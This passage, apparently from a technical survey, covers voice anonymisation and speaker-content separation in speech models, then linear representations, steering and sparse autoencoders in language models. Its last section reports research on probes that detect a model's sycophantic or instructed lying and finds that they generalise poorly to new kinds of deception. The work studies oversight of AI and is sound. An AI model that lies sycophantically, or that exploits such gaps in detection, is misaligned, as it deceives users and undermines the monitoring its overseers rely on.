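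The content codes with the least source identity in the previous section gave a high EER of 46.6%, which is evidence that they hide the reader's voice but not that they hide the reader's identity. The verifier had not been trained on the generated speech. Because the codes preserve nearly all the words, a verifier trained on such speech could probably reach an EER in the mid-thirties without any trace of the voice.

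Re-synthesis from text could separate the two causes. A researcher could transcribe the test recordings, have one synthetic voice read them all, and train the same probe on features of the synthetic speech. The probe's accuracy would estimate how much the words reveal about the speaker, and any additional accuracy on features of the real recordings would estimate what the model adds. Franzreb and colleagues similarly recommend treating their EER for re-synthesised speech as the upper limit on the privacy that any system can achieve without changing the words.

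The 2026 edition of the challenge still uses audiobooks, now in four languages. *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, by Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, reports results for two systems that transcribe speech and re-synthesise it in an artificial voice. One predicts the timing and pitch from the transcript, while the other keeps the original phone durations and modifies the original pitch and energy. All figures are percentages.

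| Language | EER, words only | Word error rate, words only | EER, durations and altered pitch kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.7 | 13.6 | 8.5 |
| French | 46.5 | 22.5 | 16.6 |
| Spanish | 45.7 | 16.3 | 10.0 |
| German | 47.3 | 31.3 | 12.1 |

With only the words left, English readers are much easier to recognise than readers of the other three languages. Miao and colleagues give no reason, but the attacking network may be better at English. It is built on WavLM, which learned from English speech, and was trained further on voice-converted LibriSpeech recordings. If so, the near-chance figures for the other languages reflect the network's poor use of their words, and French readers may be as identifiable from what they read as English readers are. The books alone can't explain the gap, since the recordings in all four languages are audiobooks. Transcription errors don't explain it either,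 because the Spanish error rate is close to the English one.

### The length of each sound

Keeping the original timing and a modified pitch lowers the EER sharply in every language. Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi (2024) isolated the contribution of timing in *Analysis of Speech Temporal Dynamics in the Context of Speaker Verification*. They computed each speaker's average duration for 38 phones. To compare two speakers, they divided the shorter average duration by the longer one for each phone, then averaged the ratios. If one person's "ee" averages 100 milliseconds and another's averages 80, the ratio for that phone is 0.8.

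The table shows the EERs in per cent for 2,338 LibriSpeech readers. For phone durations, it gives the best result from five thresholds for how often a phone had to occur.

| Utterances averaged | Speaking rate only | Phone durations | Phone durations at equal speaking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.6 | 38.9 | 45.1 |
| 10 | 22.1 | 13.6 | 19.9 |
| 60 | 11.8 | 2.5 | 3.8 |

One utterance gives little information about who is speaking, but 60 are enough to recognise almost everyone. Speaking rate explains only part of this result. Even when every utterance is adjusted to the same overall rate, people differ in which sounds they lengthen and shorten.

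An anonymisation system that changed the voice but copied the original durations had an EER of 7.0% with 60 utterances. LinearVC converts a voice frame by frame, so it also keeps the source speaker's rhythm.

When a synthesiser set the durations from a transcript, the EER with 60 utterances was still 26.3%, although none of the original timing remained. Tomashenko and colleagues suggest that a book's content influences how it is read. Franzreb and colleagues' results with phones alone point to a more direct explanation. The duration of a synthetic phone depends on the words around it, so average durations partly reflect which words a book uses.

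In *Exploiting Context-dependent Duration Features for Voice Anonymization Attack Systems*, Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi (2025) replaced the averages with a network trained on the full sequence of phones and their durations. On LibriSpeech test readers, the EER was 24.2% with one utterance and 1.8% with eight, compared with 41.9% and 26.0% for averages. But the network also receives the phones, so it can use the words as well as the timing. Franzreb and colleagues' table gives a rough idea of how much each contributes, since adding durations to the phones lowered the EER on the original LibriSpeech recordings from 30.4% to 23.7%. Timing therefore adds information about who is speaking, but for audiobooks the words already provide much of it.

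### Phone calls and repeated recordings

People choose their own words in phone calls, so speakers reading different books can't explain any leakage. In *Multimodal Speaker Verification as a Threat to Speaker Anonymization*, Garg, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2026) used calls between strangers from the Fisher collection. They disguised every utterance with a different target voice and tested speaker recognition on 1,753 speakers. For the text, they used a model that represents an author's style, trained on automatic transcripts with a word error rate of about 21%.

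The table gives the EERs in per cent when both sides of each comparison are disguised. "Averaged" means the network computes one vector per utterance and averages the vectors, and "pooled" means it combines the frames of all the utterances before computing a vector.

| Information used | 5 utterances | 10 utterances | 15 utterances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio, averaged | 43.8 | 40.3 | 37.6 |
| Transcripts | 39.6 | 32.5 | 28.2 |
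| Audio, pooled, and transcripts | 37.2 | 28.0 | 22.6 |
| Audio, pooled | 37.1 | 28.5 | 22.8 |
| Audio, pooled, trained on disguised speech | 15.1 | 8.8 | 7.0 |

Transcripts identify speakers better than averaged audio, and their advantage grows with the number of utterances, as the "sofa" and "couch" example suggests. Garg and colleagues found similar results when they controlled for conversation topic.

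The benefit of combining audio and text is less clear. Pooled audio alone works about as well as the combination for recognising speakers, although the two networks were trained differently. A network trained on anonymised speech recognises speakers far better than is possible from the transcripts, so this anonymisation system leaves much more identifying information in the speech than the words alone carry.

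Franzreb and colleagues got the near-chance figures for EdAcc by matching one utterance at a time, using a network trained mainly on audiobooks. Adding other EdAcc conversations to its training lowered the EER for re-synthesised speech from 45.9% to 43.3%. An utterance of spontaneous speech seems to reveal less about the speaker than one from a distinctive book, but the information accumulates over a long conversation.

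In *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-Form Audio*, Aggazzotti, Garg and colleagues (2025) tried to hide the identities of speakers in the Fisher calls by changing their words. To control strictly for topic, they paired calls from the same speaker only when the topics differed, and calls from different speakers only when the topic was the same. A style model could still match speakers by their wording, and did better with more utterances. Its performance fell to about chance after language models paraphrased the transcripts.

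However, paraphrasing can lose content. On one measure of similarity in meaning, where identical transcripts score 1, the paraphrases scored between 0.58 and 0.74. GPT-5 also shortened the average utterance from 9.4 to 5.6 word units. How much content this loses depends on whether content means the exact words or only the message.

### Is an accent part of the voice or the content?

Accent raises the same problem for individual sounds. Suppose someone says "ship" with the vowel of "sheep". The changed vowel belongs to the speaker if content means the intended word, but it is part of the content if content means the sounds produced. Under the second definition, a content code that omitted the vowel would be incomplete.

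*TVTSyn* (Quamer, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), a system for changing voices in real time, illustrates both views. It reduces the content features to eight numbers per frame and then to one of 4,096 codes. In the paper's plots, features from before this bottleneck form tight clusters for individual speakers. After it, the clusters are much looser, but native and non-native speakers are still separate. Quamer and colleagues explain that non-native accents alter the content of speech through substituted sounds and different stress. Later in the paper, they list accent with age and sex as a fixed trait that a future version might separate out.

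The plots can't show which view is right. If the native and non-native speakers came from different collections, recording conditions could also contribute to the gap between the two groups.

Classifiers measure more clearly how much accent survives. In *Identity leakage through accent cues in voice anonymisation*, Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to identify the accent in recordings of 13 English accents. It was right for 57% of the original recordings. After anonymisation, it was right for 28% with a system based on codes derived from HuBERT, and for 8%, which is chance, with one based on codes from a speech recogniser. The recogniser's training on transcripts probably explains the difference, because it rewards the network for treating every pronunciation of a word alike. The recogniser's codes are therefore a poor choice for anyone who regards the accent as content.

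Accent alone identified few individuals in the tests. With the HuBERT-based system, features designed to capture accent matched disguised LibriSpeech readers with an EER of 44.2%. Features designed to capture everything except timbre had an EER of 32.0%, but the lower rate may be partly because the readers read different books.

Franzreb and colleagues' figures for EdAcc suggest that pronunciation recorded in the phone sequence also helps identify speakers. With phones only, the EER rises from 42.1% on the original speech to 48.5% after re-synthesis, a larger increase than for LibriSpeech. A phone recogniser can register an unusual vowel that a transcript would replace with standard spelling. Errors in transcribing accented conversation could also explain part of the increase.

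Developers of accent conversion have to decide whether to treat accent as part of the content or part of the speaker's identity. *Rethinking Discrete Speech Representation Tokens for Accent Generation* (2026) proposes two kinds of code for different uses, one that carries the accent and one that leaves it out. It also reports that speech made with the accent-carrying codes resembled the target speaker less. The codes may mix accent with other speaker traits, but the listeners' judgements may also be unreliable, since people often associate different accents with different speakers even when told to ignore accent. *Partial Accent-Control Editing in Frozen Speech Representations for Accent Conversion* (2026) trades a stronger target accent against preserving the original speech, without assuming that the two can be fully separated.

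### What "clean" depends on

Defining clean separation requires defining content. If speaker identity is whatever distinguishes one person from another, and content is the sounds and words, then accent and word choice belong to both, and no representation can entirely separate identity from content. The table shows how the division changes with the definition of content.

| Content means | Word choice belongs to | Accent belongs to |
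|---|---|---|
| The message | Speaker | Speaker |
| The words | Content | Speaker |
| The sounds as pronounced | Content | Content |

For a given choice of C, the equation from the start of this section lets us define a content code Z as clean if I(S; Z | C) is zero. Z then reveals nothing about the speaker beyond what C does. The same accent-preserving code can fail this test when C is the words and pass it when C is the sounds as pronounced.

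In practice, the division between speaker and content depends on the system's purpose. All three editions of the VoicePrivacy challenge from 2020 to 2024 required systems to preserve the words, but the 2022 edition added intonation and the 2024 edition replaced it with emotion (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026). Quamer and colleagues evaluated *TVTSyn* with the 2024 tests but suppressed emotion as a cue to the speaker, so they consider a low emotion score a success, although it is a failure under the challenge's rules.

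Even when a study doesn't discuss whether a pronunciation difference counts as content or speaker variation, its labels usually determine the answer. The software that aligns LibriSpeech transcripts with the audio normally takes the phones from a pronunciation dictionary. If a reader says "ship" with the vowel of "sheep", the vowel is therefore still labelled as the one in "ship", and the difference counts as speaker variation or noise. If phoneticians labelled the same recordings by ear, some of that variation would count as content, and the measured leakage could change without any change to the model.

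## The claim that language models represent concepts as directions

Whether a speech model separates voice from content depends partly on how researchers define the two. This problem is larger in language models, where researchers look for concepts as different as grammatical gender, birth years and truth. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent such concepts as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted two new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method, without testing it.

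### Readable, directional and additive concepts

Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, distinguish three properties that researchers call linear. A concept is separable if a linear probe can read it. It is directional if changing only the concept always moves the vector along the same line, possibly by different distances. It is additive if the distance is also always the same, so adding one fixed vector makes the change in every case.

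In the uneven layout of Ana's and Ben's frames, changing "s" to "ee" moves Ana's frame by (5, 0) and Ben's by (1, 0). These shifts have the same direction but different lengths, so the phone is directional but not additive. Changing the speaker from Ana to Ben moves "ee" by (−2, 2) and "s" by (2, 2). These shifts have different directions, so the speaker is neither directional nor additive, although a linear probe can identify the speaker perfectly from the second number.

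A direction can have all of these properties without the model using it. Researchers test for this use by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal vectors while it runs and checking whether the output changes as intended. Lee and colleagues therefore separate claims about what a model's vectors contain from claims about what later layers do with them.

The strong version of this claim is that all the features a network uses are directions, and the weak version is that some are. A feature here is any property of the input that a researcher looks for in the vectors. Several counterexamples refute the strong version, but none can refute the weak one, because its defenders can always reply that the claim doesn't cover that feature.

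To make the hypothesis testable, Lee and colleagues propose that each claim should specify one model, one layer, one feature, one dataset and an allowed error. Each of these choices can change the result. GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, solved 75% of the analogies in one test and fewer than 30% in a larger one. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white pieces were only 62–75% accurate. Probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%, so the lower accuracy came from a poor choice of feature.

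### Concepts that can vary freely

The best-known formal version comes from Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its last layer turns the text so far into a vector λ, and the model also stores a vector γ for every token in its vocabulary. The probability that a token comes next is proportional to exp(λ · γ), which means that

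log [P("queen") / P("king")] = λ · (γ_queen − γ_king)

The difference between the two stored vectors therefore works as a linear probe for gender when the next word is one of these two. If the difference between the vectors for "woman" and "man" points the same way, one direction can serve as the probe for both pairs.

Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and the choice between English and French qualify, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian do not, because a word can't become French and Russian at once. Speaker and phone would qualify, because any speaker can produce any phone.

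The definition concerns what can vary, regardless of the correlations in actual text. If most French text were about men, a probe trained on that text might use gender to identify the language. The difference between the vectors of a word and its translation would not reflect that correlation.

Reading a concept and changing only that concept can require different directions. Suppose the direction for reading gender is (1, 0) and the direction for reading French is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to λ raises the log-odds of both the feminine word and the French word by 1. Adding (1, −1) raises the log-odds of the feminine word by 1 and leaves those of the French word unchanged. According to *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), causal separability motivates the ideal of steering without side effects.

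### Orthogonal under which inner product?

The reading and steering directions in this example would coincide if the two reading directions were at right angles. The angle between two directions depends on the inner product, the rule for multiplying two vectors that defines lengths and angles. The dot product is the usual choice, but Park and colleagues show that nothing in training favors it. Multiplying every stored token vector by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the inverse transpose of A leaves all the products λ · γ unchanged. The model's predictions and training loss therefore stay the same, but the angles between its concept directions can be very different.

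The same is true of the slanted layout, where the phone direction is (1, 0), the speaker direction is (1, 1) and the angle between them is 45 degrees. Subtracting each frame's second number from its first produces the square layout, moved one unit to the left, in which the directions are at right angles. A later layer could adjust its weights to compensate and compute exactly the same output. Alternatively, one can leave the frames alone and change the rule for multiplying vectors u and v to

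⟨u, v⟩ = u₁v₁ − u₁v₂ − u₂v₁ + 2u₂v₂

which gives 0 for (1, 0) and (1, 1).

Park and colleagues define a causal inner product as one that makes all causally separable concepts orthogonal. They prove that, under mild conditions, it turns each concept's reading direction into its steering direction. In the example with gender and French, the rule above turns (1, 0) into (1, −1), the vector that changes only the gender.

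To estimate a causal inner product, they assume that knowing one concept's value for a random word in the vocabulary gives no information about a separable concept's value. This leads to

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the token vectors. The formula is equivalent to whitening the vectors, as LEACE does, and then taking the dot product. The assumption leaves one free number per dimension, and Park and colleagues set all of these to 1 without a principle for choosing them.

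They tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B, such as gender, plural nouns and pairs of languages. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the differences between paired words aligned with a common direction much more closely than random differences did. The directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal. Adding the gender vector to the model's representation of "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word. Adding more of it pushed "king" out of the top five.

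The orthogonality is weaker evidence than it looks. Any 27 linearly independent directions are orthogonal under some inner product, so the result matters only because this inner product was derived from the whole vocabulary. Even then, whitening spreads the vectors evenly over all the dimensions, so chance overlaps are typically only about 0.016 in LLaMA-2-7B's 4,096 dimensions. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the same orthogonality occurs "practically everywhere", including where it should not.

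Among the exceptions, concepts related to verbs overlapped with one another, as did the language pairs. Capitalisation also overlapped with every language pair except the French–Spanish pair, whose languages have similar rules for capital letters.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects. A steering vector v is a difference between two points, whereas a probe's weights w are a rule for measuring points. If the coordinates are changed by a matrix A, v becomes Av and w becomes A⁻ᵀw. Even when v and w have the same number of entries, comparing them requires an inner product. None of the main versions of the hypothesis requires one, but the usual evidence for them, such as cosines, does.

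Some angles inside a network are arbitrary by this argument. In attention, a model compares positions in the text by multiplying "query" vectors with "key" vectors. The weights for both can be transformed together without changing any of the products, so what the network computes doesn't determine the angle between two query vectors. Most studies of concepts use the vectors that pass from layer to layer, which this transformation doesn't affect.

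Park and colleagues' theory also covers only the last layer, while Lee and colleagues report that experiments usually find the clearest directions in the middle layers. The theory requires pairs of words, but *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that concepts such as truthfulness have no such pairs. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park and colleagues extended the approach to concepts without natural opposites, such as "is an animal", and estimated representations for more than 900 of them in Gemma and LLaMA-3.

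### More features than dimensions

A space of d dimensions has at most d directions at right angles to one another, whichever inner product is used. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more than d features by letting their directions overlap. Each vector is then a sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

Three features in two dimensions are enough to show the consequences. The best arrangement points them 120 degrees apart, at

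v₁ = (1, 0),  v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87),  v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

so that the dot product of any two is −0.5. The table shows what happens when features are active at strength 1 and a probe reads each one by taking the dot product with its direction.

| Active features | Vector | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
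| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the network replaces negative readings with zero, it recovers a single active feature perfectly. When two features are active, it recovers each at half strength, and when three are active, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works well only for features that are rarely active together.

Intervening on one feature also interferes with the others. Adding v₁ to any vector lowers the readings of features 2 and 3 by 0.5 each. Collapsing the direction of v₁ leaves v₂ and v₃ pointing in opposite directions, at (0, 0.87) and (0, −0.87), so they cancel when equally active.

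The overlaps are smaller in larger spaces but don't disappear. For n directions in d dimensions, the largest absolute cosine is at least

√[(n − d) / (d(n − 1))]

which is 0.5 for three directions in two dimensions and 0.034 for 6,144 directions in 768. If every overlap were 0.034, with random signs, and 50 features were active at strength 1, the other 49 would typically disturb each reading by about 0.24. Directions can therefore be almost orthogonal in pairs and still interfere noticeably in combination. If models rely on superposition, steering or erasing one feature should have many small side effects.

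### Directions that steer

There is substantial evidence that language models represent some concepts as directions. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, recounts that Marks and Tegmark found a "truth direction" in 2023, which a linear probe could use to separate true from false statements across topics. Lee and colleagues list similar findings for the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, and political perspective. In Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, strengthening a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model write about the bridge.

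Researchers have also used one vector, the difference between two averages, to control whether a model refuses requests. Yao and colleagues point out that this work both adds the vector to the activations and removes its direction from them. The vector's length matters only when it is added. Both interventions work, but they support slightly different claims. Phonological vectors in speech models provide further evidence that adding a direction can change a concept in the intended way.

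A probe may predict a concept accurately using a direction that the model itself doesn't use. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) used 8,000 names to train probes that predict people's birth years from the vectors of Llama-2-7B. They then gave the model a name followed by "was born in 19" and checked which decade it predicted. To test a direction, they replaced the component of one person's vector along that direction with the component from another person's vector. If the model uses the direction, its prediction should move to the second person's decade.

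One direction came from an ordinary regression, and a second from a regression that penalises large weights, using the penalty that worked best in the swap test. A third came from training on the swaps themselves. Probe error is scaled so that always guessing the average year scores 1, and swap error is in squared decades.

| Direction | Probe error | Swap error |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | – | 13.7 |
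| Ordinary regression | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Regression with a penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Trained on swaps | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The direction that best predicts birth years has no measurable effect on the model's answers. Overfitting explains part of its low probe error, because a regression with 4,096 weights and 8,000 examples would explain about half the variation even in random numbers. But overfitting is not the whole explanation, because the same pattern appeared in a small network for which Emneby and colleagues used every possible input up to a certain length.

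They trace the problem to how regression sets its weights. If the directions are uncorrelated, the weight on each one is

w = c / (s² + k/n)

where c is the direction's covariance with the birth year, s² is its variance, k is the penalty and n is the number of examples. Without a penalty, a direction along which the vectors hardly vary gets a large weight from even a tiny covariance. With 8,000 examples, chance alone typically gives an irrelevant direction a weight of about 0.01 if its standard deviation is 1, but about 1.1 if its standard deviation is 0.01. The probe then points mostly along directions of little variance that have almost no effect on the output.

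Even the direction trained on swaps gives only partial control. Its error of 6.4 corresponds to about two and a half decades. If all ten decades were equally common, always answering with the average decade would give an error of 8.25. Other directions, layers or positions in the text presumably also influence the answer.

Steering a model's general behaviour is less reliable still. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied steering vectors for 36 behaviours and personality traits in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each vector was an average of many differences between examples that did and did not show the behaviour. Earlier work had found that a steering vector could work on average but have no effect, or the opposite effect, on some inputs.

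Braun found that steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions and when the two groups of examples were well separated along the vector. We would expect this if steering works to the extent that a behaviour is directional. He attributes the failures to behaviours that a single direction approximates badly.

He also made vectors for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt. They pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, so successful steering doesn't identify a unique direction for a concept. Similarly, probes on several gender subspaces in BERT were equally accurate.

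### When one direction is not enough

Some concepts need more than one dimension. According to Lee and colleagues, Engels and colleagues found in 2025 that language models, including GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. If the seven days are spaced equally around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), moving from Monday to Tuesday takes a shift of (−0.38, 0.78), but moving from Thursday to Friday takes a shift of (0, −0.87). No single direction represents "one day later", but a rotation of about 51 degrees moves any day to the next.

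The circle refutes the version of the hypothesis in which every feature is a single direction. But it still lies in a two-dimensional subspace, so Yao and colleagues regard it as compatible with a broader kind of linearity. Other structures in Lee and colleagues' survey include spirals for numbers in addition problems and concentric layers for word positions in a recurrent network.

A direction can also represent a concept in one context but not in another. Sonthalia and colleagues tested this in 46 vision models, using images in which the same concept can look completely different. For the change from two to three, they used handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and spheres. They matched similar images that differed in the concept and tested whether the resulting differences aligned more closely than random ones. The table gives the share of cases in which they did.

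| Change | Within one type of image | Between types of image |
|---|---|---|
| Two to three | 100.0% | 46.9% |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| Ancient to modern | 100.0% | 81.7% |

Nearly every model has a consistent direction within each type of image, but the direction often differs between types. The test for alignment is also easy to pass, because a model only has to beat chance. One model trained on labelled images passed even though the dots' direction had an average cosine of only 0.05 with the differences between spheres. In SigLIP, which learned from images with captions, the average was 0.54. Models with stronger alignment within types tended to have stronger alignment between them, so better training may merge separate directions into a shared one.

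### Languages and the attributes of cities

Comparing several languages is a harder test of separation than comparing gender with language, because some languages resemble each other more than others. *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applied Park and colleagues' method to eight European languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each of the 28 language pairs has a direction based on translated words.

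Most pairs of directions with no language in common were nearly orthogonal. Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that whitening alone could cause this, so they focus on the exceptions, which follow known relationships between the languages. For example, the Italian-to-Portuguese direction also partly separates French from Spanish text. Directions involving German overlap with the direction for capital letters, probably because German capitalises all nouns.

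Some of the 28 directions must overlap, because eight points have at most seven independent differences. If all the languages were equally far apart, two directions would have a cosine of ±0.5 if they shared a language and 0 otherwise. Only departures from this pattern are evidence that some languages are closer together than others.

Adding a language's direction raised the probability of words in that language but gave only limited control over the text the models wrote. The effect depended on the context and on how words split into tokens. Marinov and colleagues conclude that languages are largely separable but not independent, and that a safety filter built in English might carry over to Spanish better than to a more distant language.

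*RAVEL* (2024) tests separation more directly, by trying to change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. A city's attributes, for instance, include its country, language, continent, latitude and longitude. The test replaces part of the model's representation of one city with the corresponding part for another. One score measures whether the chosen attribute changes to match the second city's, and another measures whether the remaining attributes stay the same. A method has to do well on both to get a high combined score.

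The best method, which learned from examples of the desired changes, got high combined scores by replacing a part of the representation that made up 4% of its dimensions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, that would be about 164 directions for one attribute. This supports the idea that each attribute has a subspace more than the idea that it has a single direction.

Even this method had difficulty separating country from language and latitude from longitude, though it could separate language from continent. Countries and languages are closely linked, and the model may reflect that link. Separation improved in later layers. In early layers, the subspaces failed to generalise to new entities, much as speaker subspaces fail on new people.

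### Looking for features without labels

All of these methods need a researcher to choose the concept first, but a sparse autoencoder looks for features without using labels. It turns each of a model's vectors into a much longer list of numbers, sets all but a few of them to zero, and rebuilds the vector as a sum of the corresponding directions. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, and researchers hope that each direction will have one meaning.

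In the example of three features in two dimensions, the vector (0.5, 0.87) could come from features 1 and 2 at strength 1, or from features 1 and 2 at strength 2 together with feature 3 at strength 1. If we prefer the description with the fewest active features, we choose the first. If real features are also sparse, the same preference may recover them from superposition.

Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of the base version of HuBERT and the small version of Whisper. Each autoencoder expands a frame's 768 numbers into 6,144 features, of which about 50 are active at a time. To test whether the features were stable, they trained a second set of autoencoders on HuBERT from a different random starting point. They counted two features as the same if the frames that activated both made up more than half of the frames that activated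 either.

| Layer | HuBERT features found again after retraining | HuBERT features also found in Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 29% | 1.5% |
| 7 | 48% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 70% | 2.0% |
| 12 | 51% | 2.9% |

Aparin and colleagues emphasise that over half the features recur, which is true of layers 10 and 12 but not of the three lower layers in the table. These figures are for audiobook speech; at layer 12, recurrence fell to 30% for sound effects and 37% for music. The percentages include any features that never became active, so the share among active features may be higher. Hardly any features match between HuBERT and Whisper, possibly because the models learned from different data with different objectives. A sparse autoencoder therefore doesn't recover a universal list of speech features.

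The erasure experiment used recordings of five people saying the names of letters. Aparin and colleagues removed features from HuBERT's last layer in order of how well they distinguished the letter "A", and retrained a classifier after each removal. Removing 1,152 features, or 19% of the total, made "A" almost unrecognisable. Other vowels remained easy to recognise until more than 27% of the features were gone.

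The paper's abstract combines these two results and gives 19–27% as the share needed to erase a concept. Only the 19% figure measures erasure, while 27% is the point where removal begins to damage other vowels. The gap between them suggests that the features are partly specific to each vowel.

The 19% figure also depends heavily on the classifier. With a standard penalty on large weights, removing 160 to 400 features was enough to erase a vowel. Aparin and colleagues prefer the result without a penalty because that classifier can use any remaining trace of the vowel, but they warn that it was unstable because there were more features than recordings to train on. Under either setting, erasing a vowel took far more features than the one or two needed to recognise it.

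Accent was spread across more features than the vowels were. Erasing it completely took about 2,000 features, whereas Aparin and colleagues cite work on text models in which a few dozen were enough to remove gender or occupation. They didn't test whether features could identify or erase individual speakers.

Their steering experiment did have a practical use. Whisper sometimes transcribes words from recordings that contain no speech. Adjusting 100 features cut the share of such recordings that Whisper treated as speech from 37% to 11%, while its word error rate on real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. Tripling the adjustment destroyed the content of real speech, raising the word error rate to 98.4%.

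In *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate accent in four audio codecs. They trained classifiers to distinguish American from British speakers, first on each codec's averaged vectors and then on sparse features. At the sparsest setting, the classifiers' macro-F1 score fell by 16 to 20 points for one version of EnCodec and by 5 to 6 points for SpeechTokenizer.

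The comparison favours SpeechTokenizer because Wang and colleagues kept the same proportion of active features for each codec, which gave EnCodec only 7 and SpeechTokenizer 52. But another EnCodec version with a lower bitrate also had 7 and lost only 7 to 10 points, so the number of active features can't fully explain the results. In SpeechTokenizer, the classifier relied mainly on which features were active. In EnCodec, it generally did better when given only the strengths of the active features, sorted by size, than when given only which features were active. The EnCodec result is hard to reconcile with the hope that each feature has its own meaning.

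Sparse autoencoders for language models have related problems. One is feature splitting, in which a larger autoencoder divides a general feature into several narrower ones. Another is absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in *A is for Absorption* (2024). A feature for words that begin with "s" may stay inactive for the word "short" because a feature for that particular word also encodes its first letter. Training for sparsity encourages this because it penalizes two active features more than one.

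Either splitting or absorption could make a vowel easy to recognise from one or two features but hard to erase. The vowel experiment can't distinguish these effects of the autoencoder from redundancy in HuBERT itself. The number of features needed to erase a concept is therefore a poor measure of how many directions the original model uses to represent it.

Aparin and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders have had mixed success on practical tasks. They cite a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues in which sparse features had no advantage over linear probes in several classification tasks. They also cite work that successfully used sparse features to choose training data and to detect AI-generated text. Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 sparse autoencoders in 2025 and found that a better balance between sparsity and accurate reconstruction didn't always help with tasks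 such as reducing bias. In *RAVEL*, sparse autoencoders and principal component analysis had the lowest scores for changing one attribute without changing others. That fits Locatello and colleagues' earlier finding that factors are difficult to separate without labels.

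## What the speech evidence implies for larger models

Speech offers unusually good conditions for testing whether a network separates two concepts. The results support a cautious argument about language models:

1. Speaker and content are a favourable pair to separate. Both have reliable labels, their causes are largely separate, and nearly every combination of the two occurs in the data.
2. Even so, researchers have found no small subspace that contains the identity of new speakers, and their methods for removing speaker information leave some of it behind.
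3. Many concepts of interest in language models, such as honesty or intent, have vaguer definitions and closer ties to other concepts.
4. If a probe can read such a concept from a direction, or if adding the direction changes the model's behaviour, this is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the concept there and nowhere else.

### Is speech a favourable case?

A single vocal tract produces both voice and content, so their causes overlap more than the argument allows. Some mixing in speech models could therefore come from acoustics and have no counterpart in text. However, HuBERT's speaker subspace failed mainly because it did not contain the identity of new speakers, rather than because of mixing.

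The number of classes is a better reason for doubt. A statement is either true or false, so linear erasure has to remove only one direction, but each new speaker can add another. After LEACE, a linear probe found little trace of gender in BERT but could often still identify new speakers in HuBERT. If this is right, the speech results suggest that erasure will have trouble with open-ended concepts, such as which person a text is about, and much less trouble with yes-or-no concepts.

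LEACE can also leave traces of two-valued concepts. Naowarat and colleagues repeated their test on a BERT model that had been further trained to predict professions. The training made gender less prominent, since a probe limited to random directions predicted it less well than before. But LEACE left more of it behind. After erasure, a new probe predicted gender with 68.5% accuracy, compared with 58.6% before the extra training and 53.5% from always guessing the more common gender. Most language models in use have also had further training of some kind.

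### Honesty as a test case

There are many ways to be dishonest, even though honesty looks like a yes-or-no concept. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from 2024, to separate true from false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They also tested two kinds of lying. In sycophantic lying, the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. In the other kind, the prompt asks for dishonest statements, so a true statement counts as the lie because it goes against what the user expects.

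Ying and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random honest example above a random dishonest one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, and those trained on one kind of truth generally worked on the other four. But they scored only about 0.55 on both kinds of lying.

The failure resembles that of speaker subspaces on new people, and more varied data helped in both cases. A single probe trained on every kind of data did about as well on each kind as the best specialised probe. Ying and colleagues still warn that even a broadly trained detector may miss new types of deception.

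They also tested containment by erasing one kind of truth from the vectors with LEACE. New probes could then detect that kind no better than chance, but probes for the other kinds remained perfectly accurate on their own data. A subspace that contains one kind of truth therefore need not contain truth in general.

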